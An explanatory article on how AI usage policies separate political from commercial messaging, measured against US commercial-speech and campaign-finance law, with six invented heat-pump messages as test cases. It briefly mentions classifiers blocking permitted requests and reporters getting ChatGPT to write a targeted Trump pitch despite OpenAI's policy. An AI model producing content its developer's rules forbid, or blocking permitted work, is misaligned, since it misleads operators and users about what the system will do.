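# Where AI Usage Policies Draw the Line Between Commercial and Political Speech

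## Why does it matter whether a message is commercial or political?

AI developers publish usage policies, which are rules on what people may not do with their models. Most of these rules are unsurprising, such as bans on malware, weapons and fraud. Several developers also forbid or limit political content but leave ordinary advertising largely alone, so a shop may be allowed to write a mass mailing with the same model that a candidate may not use for one. Here "political" speech is speech about government, candidates, laws or public questions, and "commercial" speech is, roughly, speech that proposes a sale or promotes a product for profit.

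OpenAI markets ChatGPT, its chatbot, to businesses for tasks that it prohibits in political campaigning. *ChatGPT for marketing teams* (2026), its guide for business customers, recommends the chatbot for drafting email campaigns and ads and for tailoring messages to different audiences, and promises that teams will "personalize at scale". A sales page, *AI for your marketing team’s most ambitious work*, also offers a connection between ChatGPT and customer data in outside software such as HubSpot, as well as advertising space inside ChatGPT. But *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that interprets OpenAI's policy, bars anyone from using the models to produce campaign emails at scale or to tailor campaign messages to segments of the public, even if a person reads each message before it goes out. Candidates cannot buy the advertising space either, because OpenAI bans political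 ads on its platform, as it confirmed in *Election information and safeguards in 2026*.

Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that 39 candidates for Congress reported paying for an OpenAI subscription this election cycle. That breaks no rule in itself, since OpenAI lets campaigns use ChatGPT for research, planning and speeches that a person will deliver. But OpenAI applies the restriction to every user, not only campaigns, so a volunteer, a trade union or a shopkeeper with strong views on a ballot measure has to work out whether an email counts as commercial or political.

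How many people such a line affects depends on where the developer draws it. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from a single week. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on the consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Restricting politics in the wide sense would therefore affect roughly eleven times as many conversations as restricting elections, and many of the extra ones would come from people following the news or trying to deal with a government office. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. These figures leave out businesses that run Claude inside their own software, where a mass mailing is more likely to start.

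### Whom a usage policy binds

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including individuals who use the app, businesses that build their own products on the model, customers who reach it through a cloud provider or reseller, and the end users of all those products. If a charity subscribes to a newsletter service that passes the charity's requests to Claude, the policy binds both the newsletter company and the charity, even if the charity has never heard of Anthropic.

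The document has three parts: prohibitions that apply to everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for particular products. In high-risk uses, such as medical advice or loan decisions, a qualified person must review the output. The product guidelines include a rule that chatbots that talk to the public must disclose that they are AI. Anthropic does not exclude any industry as such, so a political consultancy or an advertising agency can be a customer as long as it uses the model within the rules.

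These are private rules, so the developer can revise them when it sees fit and make exceptions. Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI may exempt particular partners case by case. Revisions can be large. OpenAI once restricted some commercial writing too, but has since relaxed its position. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) has an entry from February 2021 clarifying that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Five years later, its marketing guide suggests rewriting one piece of copy for email, social media and blogs.

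### How developers enforce the rules

Enforcement begins with the model, which developers train and test to decline some requests. In April 2026 Anthropic described a test with 600 prompts about elections: 300 harmful ones, such as requests for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 handled every prompt as Anthropic wanted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 99.8% of cases. The legitimate prompts included requests to create campaign content, so a model that refused those would have scored lower, even though some of the same requests, made in bulk, would break OpenAI's rules. A score like this measures how closely a model follows its own developer's definitions, not whether those definitions are good.

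Separate programs called classifiers sort requests or outputs into allowed and suspect. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists them alongside reasoning models, blocklists, user reports and human reviewers. When the software detects a problem in ChatGPT, OpenAI will typically warn the user or block the reply, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. A classifier can block a permitted use (a false positive) or let a forbidden one through (a false negative), and forbidden political text has gotten through. In 2023 OpenAI told the news site Semafor that it was developing a classifier for requests that would generate large volumes of apparent campaign or lobbying text. Months later, Washington Post reporters could still get a pitch for Trump aimed at suburban women in their forties, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited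 for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*.

A user's request can be blocked even if the user did nothing wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that its real-time safeguards may block outputs that its policy permits.

The most severe penalty is losing the account. Anthropic may warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI has a similar range of penalties, though it describes bans on ChatGPT as rare. Both companies take appeals. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a number equal to just over a tenth of the appeals. These figures cover every kind of breach, including use from countries Anthropic does not serve, and the company does not report political cases separately. They do show that Anthropic bans accounts routinely and sometimes finds that a ban was a mistake.

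### Why the law is a comparison and not a duty

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress, states, cities and public agencies from abridging freedom of speech, but it does not apply to private companies. If a city forbade printers to print leaflets against the mayor, the printers could sue the city and would very likely win. The First Amendment would not stop a printer from turning down the leaflet because he disliked politics, though other laws might. The same is true of an AI developer that declines to produce a campaign email.

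No developer, then, has a constitutional duty to classify messages as the courts do, but the legal categories are still the obvious comparison for the policies. Courts and election regulators have had to classify difficult messages for decades and give reasons that the losing side could challenge. AI usage policies also tend to restrict political speech more than advertising, while US courts generally give political speech the most protection and advertising less. The First Amendment does not settle whether a private company should follow free-speech principles anyway.

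The law does affect users indirectly, because Anthropic forbids customers to use its products to break any applicable law. A political ad that lacks a legally required disclosure could therefore breach the policy as well as the statute, even if the policy doesn't mention that kind of ad.

### Subject rules and conduct rules

A subject rule forbids or limits content because of what it is about. OpenAI has one in its list of prohibited uses, where "political campaigning, lobbying" appears next to election interference. A conduct rule forbids a way of making or sending content, such as automation, deception or targeting (using data about individuals to choose who gets which message). Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company added a conduct rule after seeing state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms run networks of fake accounts and invented news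 sites with Claude's help. The new section, in force since 12 November, brings together bans that were already scattered across the policy and covers deceptive activity "whether political or commercial". It prohibits both a restaurant from having Claude write fake reviews and a ministry from having Claude write posts by imaginary citizens.

Changing a message's topic while keeping the method the same shows whether a rule is about subject or conduct. For example, an email sent in 5,000 personalised versions could advertise kettles or a political candidate. A rule that allows only one of these emails is about subject, while a rule that allows both or forbids both is about conduct.

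Many rules depend on both a message's subject and how it is sent. OpenAI's help page defines political campaigning as "scaled" messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. That definition excludes a single speech for a candidate, which isn't scaled, and a million emails advertising kettles, which aren't political. Anthropic forbids automated calls to voters or public officials at scale if the calls conceal that they are automated, which is a rule about conduct that applies only in a political setting.

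Both kinds of rule have drawbacks. A subject rule tends to catch harmless work on the same subject. Anthropic gave this as a reason for narrowing its earlier blanket ban in 2025, after users said the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. A subject rule also requires a person or classifier to decide what a message is about. A conduct rule avoids that decision but depends on facts outside the chat window, such as whether the accounts are real, who paid, and how many people will get the email. The developer often sees little beyond the request, and a customer can ask for 5,000 emails in 5,000 separate requests.

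### Six messages

Most of the difficulty comes from messages that sell something and argue about public affairs at the same time, or that do neither quite openly. The six invented examples below all concern home heating, which companies, charities and politicians all have reasons to discuss. A heat pump, which competes with gas heating, is an electric device that warms a building with heat from the air or ground outside.

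1. A heat-pump maker: "Our pumps cut heating bills by a third. Order today."
2. The same maker: "Tell your senator to keep the heat-pump tax credit."
3. A gas utility answering press criticism, with no offer of sale: "Our pipes are the safest in the country."
4. A health charity: "Gas heating makes children ill."
5. The charity, five weeks before an election: "Senator Marsh voted to keep gas heating. Call her and ask why."
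6. A campaign email, "Vote Marsh out," in 5,000 versions fitted to each reader.

Messages 1 and 6 are easy to describe because the maker asks for an order and the campaign asks for a vote. Message 6 also comes in 5,000 versions, which is independent of its politics, so a developer could object to it on grounds of subject, conduct or both.

Message 2 is hard to classify. The maker stands to gain from the tax credit, which makes its pumps cheaper for buyers. But it offers nothing for sale in the message and asks citizens to press a legislator about a law.

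Message 3 is hard to classify because boasting about safe pipes helps the utility keep customers, as an advertisement might, but the utility is also answering its critics in a public argument about safety.

Message 4 mentions no product for sale, no law and no politician, and reads as a plain health claim. But in a town about to vote on banning gas in new homes, the same five words support one side.

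In Message 5, a charity names a senator shortly before an election and criticises her record, but it asks people to phone her and says nothing about how to vote.

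## How do US courts recognise commercial speech?

US courts agree that a message is commercial speech if it only proposes a sale, as when the heat-pump maker in Message 1 asks for an order. For other messages, the Supreme Court has offered several definitions since 1976 without settling on one, and judges still disagree about whether brochures, press releases and letters to newspapers count.

How far a government may restrict speech depends on whether courts classify it as commercial. When a law restricts ordinary speech because of its content, the government must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Lawyers call this strict scrutiny, and few laws survive it. For commercial speech, the government needs only a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the restriction (intermediate scrutiny). It may also ban false or misleading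 commercial messages outright. Courts cannot hold political speakers liable for a falsehood without proof that it was deliberate or reckless, as Greenhouse (2003) explained in the New York Times article *Nike Free Speech Case Is Unexpectedly Returned to California*.

### From no protection to partial protection

The first American case on commercial speech, *Valentine v. Chrestensen* (1942), involved a leaflet that combined advertising with protest. A man exhibiting a former Navy submarine in New York wanted to hand out leaflets for his tours, but a city rule barred commercial leaflets from the streets. *Commercial Speech and the First Amendment in the 21st Century* recounts that he then printed a two-sided leaflet, advertising the submarine on one side and protesting the city's refusal to let him use a pier on the other. The Supreme Court thought he had added the protest to get round the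 rule, and it ruled for the city. It held, citing nothing in support, that the Constitution did not restrain the government from regulating "purely commercial advertising".

Post (2000), in *The Constitutional Status of Commercial Speech*, dates the modern doctrine to 1976, when the Court abandoned the view that the First Amendment does not protect commercial speech. A year earlier it had sided with a Virginia newspaper editor who ran an advertisement for legal abortions in New York, because the advertisement contained facts of public interest. The 1976 case, *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council*, had no such political element. Virginia treated any pharmacist who advertised the price of a prescription drug as guilty of unprofessional conduct, and the Supreme Court struck the rule down. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a consumer's interest in prices may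 be "as keen, if not keener by far" than their interest in the most urgent political debate. Hudson (2009), in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council, Inc*, quotes the only dissenter, Justice William Rehnquist, who warned that the ruling would open the way to "active promotion of prescription drugs, liquor, cigarettes" and other products that states had preferred to discourage.

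Blackmun still left governments more power over advertising than over political speech, and he gave two reasons in a footnote. Advertisers can check their claims more easily than reporters or political commentators can, because they usually describe a product that they provide and know best. Reasonable regulation is also unlikely to stop them from advertising, because they need to advertise to make a profit. Later rulings added a third reason, that a state's power to regulate sales extends to speech closely tied to them.

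Justice Joyce Kennard later set out all three reasons in the California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), a case about Nike's factories. She pointed out that courts tolerate fewer errors in advertising because advertisers can verify what they say and are unlikely to fall silent, not because the subject of advertising matters less to the public. Both points fit a typical advertiser making a factual claim about its own product, such as a heat-pump maker that can measure what its pumps save. They apply much less to a company's opinion of a tax law.

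### The Central Hudson test

Judges took their standard test for restrictions on commercial speech from the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator had ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It kept the ban after the shortage ended, and one of the companies sued. Justice Lewis Powell set out four steps:

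1. The court checks that the message concerns a lawful activity and does not mislead. If it fails here, the First Amendment gives it no protection.
2. The court decides whether the government has a substantial interest in restricting the message.
3. If so, the government must show that the restriction directly advances that interest.
4. Finally, the government must show that the restriction is no more extensive than the interest requires.

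The New York ban passed the first three steps. Electricity was legal and the advertisements were honest, saving energy was a substantial interest, and less advertising would probably mean less consumption. The ban failed the fourth because it also blocked advertisements that would have saved energy. The company wanted to promote heat pumps, which both sides agreed were a major improvement in electric heating.

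On the same day, the Court decided a second case against the same regulator. Consolidated Edison, another New York utility, had put leaflets in favour of nuclear power in its customers' bills, and the regulator had banned inserts that discussed controversial public issues. Although the utility stood to gain from nuclear power, the Court did not treat the leaflets as advertising. It gave them full protection and struck down the ban. Whether a utility's speech counted as commercial or political could therefore vary from one document to the next.

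In 1989 the Court loosened the fourth step, requiring only that a restriction be a reasonable fit for its purpose, rather than the mildest one available. Truthful advertisers have still won many of these cases. In *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996), for instance, the justices struck down the state's ban on advertising alcohol prices.

Lower courts were still using the test in 2026. In July a federal judge in California relied on it, among other grounds, to strike down a state law on what companies may say about recyclability. 600 Camp's *Apps, Speech, and Commerce* (2026), a blog post, describes a June ruling by the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi on a Texas law about app stores. The judges held that app listings probably count, at most, as commercial speech. They included listings for free apps, because users provide their data in exchange. The ruling was preliminary,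 but it broadens the idea of a sale considerably, since most free online services collect data. The judges did not change the standard, and required only a reasonable fit.

### Bolger and the three factors

Courts apply the Central Hudson steps once they have decided that speech is commercial. *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983) is the Supreme Court's fullest attempt to explain how to decide that. Youngs made and sold condoms and wanted to mail unsolicited advertisements to the public. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, it sued in 1979 to challenge an 1873 federal statute that made such mailings illegal.

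Some of the mailings were ordinary flyers. The informational pamphlets were harder to classify because they mixed promotion with advice on venereal disease and family planning. One of these, *Plain Talk about Venereal Disease*, discussed condoms in general and mentioned Youngs only at the end, as the pamphlet's sponsor.

Justice Thurgood Marshall considered three features of the pamphlets and found that none was enough by itself to make them commercial speech. Youngs conceded that they were advertisements, but people also buy advertising space for political causes, as civil rights campaigners did in the New York Times in 1960. The pamphlets also mentioned a product, and Youngs had a financial motive. Together, though, the three features gave "strong support" for calling the pamphlets commercial speech. Marshall added in footnotes that a text could be commercial without all three, and without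 naming a company's brand, because a firm that dominates its market gains from any praise of the product and a trade association can promote a product for all its members.

Marshall also found that the health advice did not change the result. He wrote that companies should not be able to escape the rules on misleading product information by adding references to public issues, since they already have full protection when they comment on those issues directly.

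Youngs won anyway. The pamphlets were accurate, and the justices did not accept that the government could ban them to spare recipients offence, because anyone who disliked a pamphlet could throw it away.

Marshall did not say how much weight each factor carries, so judges can weigh them differently. In 1985 California's highest court held that a lawyer's mass mailings were commercial speech because they met two of the three factors, even though they were not in the form of an advertisement.

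### Messages that mix selling and arguing

*Bolger* left open what to do when a speaker cannot separate the sales talk from the rest. *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988) addressed such a case. North Carolina required paid fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities, and argued that this rule regulated commercial speech. The justices answered that, even if the disclosure was commercial, it was "inextricably intertwined" with an appeal for a cause, and that courts could not sensibly apply one test to one phrase and another test to the next. They gave the whole appeal full protection.

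A year later, in *Board of Trustees of the State University of New York v. Fox*, the Supreme Court made clear how narrow the exception in *Riley* was. A company had sold housewares at Tupperware parties in student dormitories, breaking a university rule against private business on campus. The sellers also taught some home economics, and the students who challenged the rule argued that these lessons made the parties more than commercial. Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed, because a person can teach home economics without selling housewares. In *Riley*, by contrast, the law had required speakers to combine the two kinds of speech. After *Fox*, a seller who chooses to combine a lecture with a sales pitch does not get full protection for the pitch.

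Companies also promote themselves without offering anything for sale. In 2009 a Chicago supermarket chain, Jewel-Osco, ran a page in a special issue of Sports Illustrated congratulating the basketball player Michael Jordan on entering the Hall of Fame. The page carried the chain's logo and slogan but mentioned no groceries. Jordan sued, and the trial judge held that the page was noncommercial. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed in *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores* (2014). The judges saw the page as image advertising, which builds goodwill so that people will shop at the store later, and held that the congratulations did not make it noncommercial.

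The *Jordan* decision extends commercial speech well beyond offers of sale. But nearly everything a company publishes under its own name might improve its image, including its opinions about Congress, so some other feature has to distinguish an image advertisement from a company's contribution to a public argument.

### Kasky v. Nike

Nike's reply to its critics was both commercial and political speech. From October 1996, television and newspaper reports alleged that workers who made Nike shoes in Asia earned less than the legal minimum, had to work illegal amounts of overtime, suffered physical and sexual abuse, and handled toxic chemicals without protection. Subcontractors in China, Vietnam and Indonesia ran most of the factories. Nike had revenues of $9.2 billion in 1997 and spent almost $1 billion on advertising and marketing. It replied with press releases and with letters to newspapers,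 university presidents and athletic directors. It also commissioned a report from Andrew Young, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, who found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions. Nike bought full-page newspaper advertisements to publicise his findings.

In 1998, San Francisco resident Marc Kasky sued Nike, alleging that it had falsely claimed, among other things, that its workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and were safe from abuse. California's consumer laws then let any resident sue a company on behalf of the public, even over misleading statements made by mistake. Goldstein (2003), in *Nike v. Kasky and the Definition of "Commercial Speech"*, notes that Kasky did not say he had bought shoes because of the claims, or that Nike had lied on purpose. He wanted the company to hand over its profits from the alleged deception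 and pay for a corrective campaign.

Two lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning that Nike had been taking part in a public debate. The California Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three. At this stage it had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial.

Kennard, who wrote for the majority, looked at the speaker, the intended audience and the content. In a typical case of commercial speech, the speaker sells goods or services, and Nike sold shoes. The audience is customers, or people such as reporters who may influence them. University athletic departments buy a lot of shoes, and a Nike director had told a newspaper editor that shoppers should remember Nike's factory record "during the shopping season". The content is factual claims about the speaker's own products or operations, made to promote sales. Kennard included claims about how the products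 are made, since many buyers care about that. Nike's statements met all three conditions.

She then tied the test to the reasons commercial speech gets less protection. Nike was in a position to know what its factories paid workers, she reasoned, and a company that wants to sell shoes will keep defending itself even if it must check its facts first.

Under Kennard's ruling, only Nike's factual claims could expose it to a lawsuit. Its opinions about globalisation, or about how far American companies should answer for foreign factories, kept full protection. Factual claims could still be commercial speech when they replied to a critic, and Kennard cited a 1977 federal appeals court decision as precedent. In that case, a trade association had denied that any evidence linked eggs to heart disease after publicity about cholesterol hurt sales, and the court treated the denials as commercial speech.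 Kennard offered her test only for laws against deceptive advertising, and left open whether the same statements would be commercial for other purposes.

Under this test, classifying a message takes more than its words. If an economist had published Nike's wage figures in an academic article, the figures would have been noncommercial speech, and the economist would not have been liable for an honest mistake. A judge can find out who wrote a letter and who received it, but an AI developer often cannot get that information.

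Justice Ming Chin, in a dissent that Justice Marvin Baxter joined, objected that the ruling handicapped one side of a debate, because Nike's critics could make mistakes about its factories with little legal risk while Nike could be sued for any inaccurate claim. He also thought that Nike could not explain its views on foreign labour without describing its own factories, so its facts and opinions were inseparable, like the speech in *Riley*. Kennard, citing *Fox*, replied that no law had made Nike combine the two.

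Justice Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting separately, argued that courts should identify commercial speech by its content, whereas two of Kennard's three elements concern the speaker and the audience. She also feared that the test had no limit, because companies themselves are for sale and every public statement affects their value. One of her examples was a nonprofit publisher's scientific articles claiming that its journals were cheaper and more important than commercial ones. A federal court had given those articles full protection, but Brown said they would be commercial speech under Kennard's test.

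Kennard had the stronger argument on wages and working hours, which Nike could check and outsiders mostly could not. Her reasoning fits some of the other statements poorly. Kasky also sued over Nike's claim that the Young report proved the company was operating morally, which is closer to an argument than to a checkable fact.

### What happened after the ruling

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal and received about three dozen briefs. The Bush administration, the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation that had criticised Nike, supported the company. Seventeen states backed Kasky. In June 2003, after hearing arguments, the justices dismissed the case without deciding it, apparently by six votes to three.

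Justice John Paul Stevens, with two colleagues, thought the Court should not decide the case before a trial had established the facts. He described Nike's statements as a blend of commercial speech, noncommercial speech and public debate. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, wanted to decide the case and thought Nike would probably win. He objected that California's law let a "purely ideological plaintiff" take a political quarrel to court. Five of the nine justices thus disagreed with the California Supreme Court's view that the statements were simply commercial, but the dismissal set no precedent.

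Nike settled in September 2003. The Fair Labor Association (2003), a group of companies (including Nike), universities and charities that monitors factories, announced that it would receive $1.5 million. According to *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2003), free speech advocates were disappointed because they had hoped for a ruling in favour of companies and the California decision now stood.

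The US Supreme Court has not overturned it, though Goldstein, who had worked on Nike's brief, predicted that this was inevitable. The California Supreme Court used Kennard's test again in 2022, holding that Sony's claims about who sang on a posthumous Michael Jackson album were commercial speech.

### Is the category worth keeping?

Some critics want to abolish the distinction. In *44 Liquormart*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that he saw no "philosophical or historical basis" for ranking commercial speech below other speech. He thought a state had no legitimate interest in keeping adults ignorant about a legal product to influence what they buy, so a court should not have to weigh that interest. In the same case, Justice Antonin Scalia said he shared Thomas's discomfort with the Central Hudson test.

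*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) moved the Court somewhat closer to Thomas's view. Pharmacies sold records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies' sales staff used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont barred the sale and use of these records for marketing unless the doctor agreed, but allowed other uses such as research. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for six justices, held that the law deserved "heightened" scrutiny because it singled out marketing and the companies that did it. He added that Vermont would also lose under the ordinary commercial speech test, so he did not have to replace that test. The law failed in large part because it restricted this kind of targeting only when the purpose was to sell.

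Other critics find the category too vague to use. Brown quoted Post's remark that the "impossibility" of defining it had "haunted" judges and scholars. Goldstein counted three inconsistent definitions in Supreme Court cases since 1980. Central Hudson, for instance, defines commercial speech both as speech that proposes a transaction and, more broadly, as expression related "solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience". Nike's statements do not fit the narrower definition, and Goldstein argued that they do not fit the broader one either, because many of the readers Nike hoped to persuade were boycotting it for moral reasons. The Federalist Society's *Nike v. Kasky*, an essay by a lawyer who had filed a brief on Nike's side, proposes discarding the doctrine, which has ranged from no protection to nearly full protection in 60 years.

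Most of these complaints concern the edges of the category, which can be uncertain without making it useless. Nobody in these cases doubted that a price list was commercial. Without the category, courts would have to give a false claim about a heat pump the same allowance for honest error as a false claim about a senator, or give senators' critics less. Post himself defended a version of the doctrine. He reasoned that people who argue in public are taking part in self-government, while advertisers mainly supply information, so the law should protect advertising for what it tells the audience, and a false price tells them nothing useful.

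For difficult cases, Stevens suggested in 1995 that any definition of commercial speech should follow the reason for regulating it more heavily, which for him was its potential to mislead consumers. A court would then ask what harm would result from permitting the message, instead of counting features as in *Bolger*. This is the most promising answer to the critics, but it gives less help to anyone who needs to sort messages quickly, because the label comes only after the analysis.

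### The six messages

The heat-pump maker's "Order today" in Message 1 is commercial speech under every definition. If the claim that the pumps cut bills by a third is false, a state can ban it or fine the company. If the claim is true, a ban has to pass the Central Hudson test.

Message 2, in which the same maker asks people to tell their senator to keep the heat-pump tax credit, is almost certainly noncommercial. If the maker buys space for it, all three *Bolger* factors are arguably present, because the message is a paid advertisement that mentions a product and the maker hopes to profit. But Marshall said in the same opinion that companies get full protection when they comment directly on public issues, and the message makes no factual claim about the maker's pumps that a regulator could check. Adding "our pumps cut heating bills by a third" would not make the appeal about the tax credit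 commercial, and under *Fox* the appeal would not protect the claim about bills.

Courts could reasonably disagree about Message 3, the gas utility's "Our pipes are the safest in the country". It would probably be commercial speech in California, because the utility sells gas, its customers will read the message, and pipe safety is a fact about its own operations. Chin and Brown would call it noncommercial because the public is arguing about the safety of the pipes. The *Jordan* judges might see an image advertisement, particularly if the utility paid for the space and added its logo. Kennard's reasons fit imperfectly too, because the utility knows its own accident record but "safest in the country" is also a claim about other utilities' pipes. In November 2025, a Connecticut judge faced a related dispute and allowed the state's consumer-protection case against Exxon Mobil over allegedly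 misleading environmental claims to proceed.

Whether Message 4 is commercial depends almost entirely on who says it. "Gas heating makes children ill" is noncommercial when a health charity says it, because the charity sells no heating. If the heat-pump maker said it, a court might see an advertisement that disparages a rival product, though Kennard expressly declined to decide how to treat false statements about competitors. In July 2026 a federal appeals court in Denver drew a similar line in a case about pet food, holding that a manufacturer's disparaging statements were commercial speech but those of its affiliated vets and nonprofits were not. Hidden funding from a competitor may not be enough to make speech commercial. In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington treated a critical blog and report about a Chinese chipmaker as noncommercial, despite allegations that a competitor had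 funded them. If the heat-pump maker quietly paid for the charity's campaign, a court might still give the charity full protection.

Messages 5 and 6 sell nothing, so they are noncommercial. Under *Riley*, the charity's criticism of Senator Marsh would stay noncommercial even if it also asked for donations. Sending "Vote Marsh out" in 5,000 personalised versions would not make it commercial either, because courts classify a message by its purpose and content, not the number of copies. Messages 2 and 4 are also noncommercial outside California, and perhaps inside it. Commercial-speech law does not distinguish further among these four messages, and the distinctions that matter for Messages 2, 5 and 6 come from election and lobbying law.

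## How does US law separate campaign, issue and lobbying messages?

US law sorts political messages mainly by what they ask people to do. Campaign messages ask for a vote, issue messages argue about a public question, and lobbying messages press officials about a law or a decision. Congress has applied spending rules, public reporting requirements and taxes to some of these messages but not others, so one sentence in an advertisement can determine whether those rules apply. But in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the leading case on campaign money, the Supreme Court held that advocacy for or against a candidate is "no less entitled to protection" than discussion of policy.

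### Why campaign law needs a line

Congress has tried for more than a century to keep large payments from buying influence over politicians. In 1907 it barred corporations from spending money to influence federal elections, and in 1947 it did the same to unions, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. After the fundraising scandals around President Nixon's 1972 campaign, it also limited what people could give to candidates and what anyone could spend for or against them.

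A limit on spending is also a limit on speech, because almost every way of reaching the public costs money. *The Constitutionality of Campaign Finance Regulation*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes a conflict between free political debate and the corruption that unregulated money can bring. Campaign finance laws therefore have to identify the payments they cover. A cheque made out to a candidate is easy to classify. A newspaper advertisement praising a senator's vote on taxes is harder to classify if someone outside the campaign paid for it, because it might be about taxes or about the senator's re-election.

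### Buckley and the explicit words

One of the ceilings made it a crime for an ordinary person or group to spend more than $1,000 a year "relative to a clearly identified candidate". A full-page advertisement in one big-city newspaper cost $6,971.04 at the time. In *Buckley*, the justices began with the ceiling's wording. Someone who risks a year in prison has to know in advance which advertisements count, and "relative to" gives little guidance. The justices thought they could read the phrase as "advocating the election or defeat of" a candidate, but even that left too much doubt. Politicians in office take positions on nearly every public issue, so anyone who criticises a law may also be criticising the people who voted for it. Speakers who cannot tell how a prosecutor will understand them will "hedge and trim" what they say.

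The Court therefore read the ceiling as covering only messages that advocate the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate "in express terms". Its footnote 52 gave examples, which the Federal Election Commission, the agency that enforces these laws, reprinted in a 2002 notice: "vote for", "elect", "support", "cast your ballot for", "Smith for Congress", "vote against", "defeat" and "reject". Lawyers call these the magic words, and a message that uses them or an equivalent is express advocacy.

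The Court then struck down the narrowed ceiling. The justices thought a limit on express advocacy would do little against corruption, because people who wanted to buy influence could write useful advertisements without the forbidden words. To suppose otherwise would "naively underestimate the ingenuity" of such people. The justices also thought independent spending, which the spender does not arrange with the candidate, was less likely to be part of a corrupt bargain. They upheld limits on contributions to candidates. They also upheld a requirement that people report independent express advocacy spending of more than $100 a year, because voters learn something from knowing who backs a candidate.

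After *Buckley*, the express advocacy test determined who had to report independent spending and, from 1986, which advertisements corporations could not pay for out of their general funds. Some judges read the test very literally. Syfert's *Fed. Election Comm'n v. Cent. Long Island Tax Reform Immediately Comm* summarises a 1980 case in which a federal appeals court in New York considered a tax reform group's bulletin on politicians' voting records. The judges wrote that the words "expressly advocating" "mean exactly what they say", and they ordered the dismissal of the Commission's complaint because the bulletin did not urge anyone to elect or defeat a candidate.

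### Advertisements that avoided the words

Political sponsors found ways around the test, as the justices had predicted. In the 1996 elections, both parties used soft money, donations that the contribution limits did not cover, to pay for what they called issue advertising. A typical advertisement attacked a candidate's record and then asked viewers to phone the candidate rather than vote for the opponent. A Senate committee that investigated the 1996 campaigns reported that these advertisements served the same purposes as express advocacy and that the campaigns had often helped control them.

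Because the reporting rules did not apply either, sponsors could hide behind invented names. In *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission* (2003), the Supreme Court noted that Citizens for Better Medicare was a platform for drug manufacturers, and that Republicans for Clean Air consisted of two brothers, who spent $25 million on advertisements for their preferred presidential candidate in 2000. The Court also cited a person involved in a union-backed group, who explained that in some places an advertisement worked much better under the name "Coalition to Make our Voices Heard" than under that of the AFL-CIO, the union federation.

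### The electioneering communication of 2002

Congress responded with the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, which created a category called electioneering communications. To qualify, a message must refer to a clearly identified candidate for federal office and air on broadcast, cable or satellite within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary or party convention, regardless of how its request is worded. If the candidate is running for the House or Senate, at least 50,000 people in the district or state must also be able to receive the message.

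Someone can apply this definition with a calendar and a station's audience figures, without judging the sponsor's intent. The regulations in eCFR's *Scope and Definitions* add that a message doesn't have to name the candidate, because an unambiguous reference such as "your Congressman" or "the incumbent" is enough. But the definition excludes newspapers, billboards, mailings, phone calls and everything sent over the internet, including email, so the same film falls outside it when a sponsor puts it on a website.

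The Act barred corporations and unions from paying for electioneering communications from their general funds. Five justices upheld the ban in *McConnell*, to the extent that the advertisements it covered were the "functional equivalent" of express advocacy. They relied partly on studies in which students judged whether each advertisement seemed meant to promote a position on an issue or to help or harm a candidate. The justices did not explain how a court should classify an individual advertisement.

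### The Wisconsin Right to Life test

They had to do so four years later. In the summer of 2004 Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, began running a radio advertisement called "Wedding". When a pastor asks who is giving away the bride, her father replies with tips on installing drywall. A narrator then complains that senators are delaying votes on judicial nominees and asks listeners to tell Wisconsin's two senators, Russ Feingold and Herb Kohl, to oppose the delays. Feingold, a sponsor of the 2002 Act, was on the ballot in the September primary. From 15 August the advertisement would therefore be an electioneering communication, and paying for it with the group's general funds would be a crime. The group sued, failed to get a court order in time, and kept the advertisement off the air.

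The Supreme Court ruled for the group by five votes to four in *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life, Inc.* (2007). Chief Justice John Roberts, in an opinion that only Justice Samuel Alito joined in full, wrote that an advertisement is the functional equivalent of express advocacy only if it is "susceptible of no reasonable interpretation" except as an appeal to vote for or against a specific candidate. The group's advertisement "Wedding" clearly fell outside that definition. It took a position on a matter before the Senate and asked the public to contact senators about it, without mentioning an election, a party or anyone's fitness for office.

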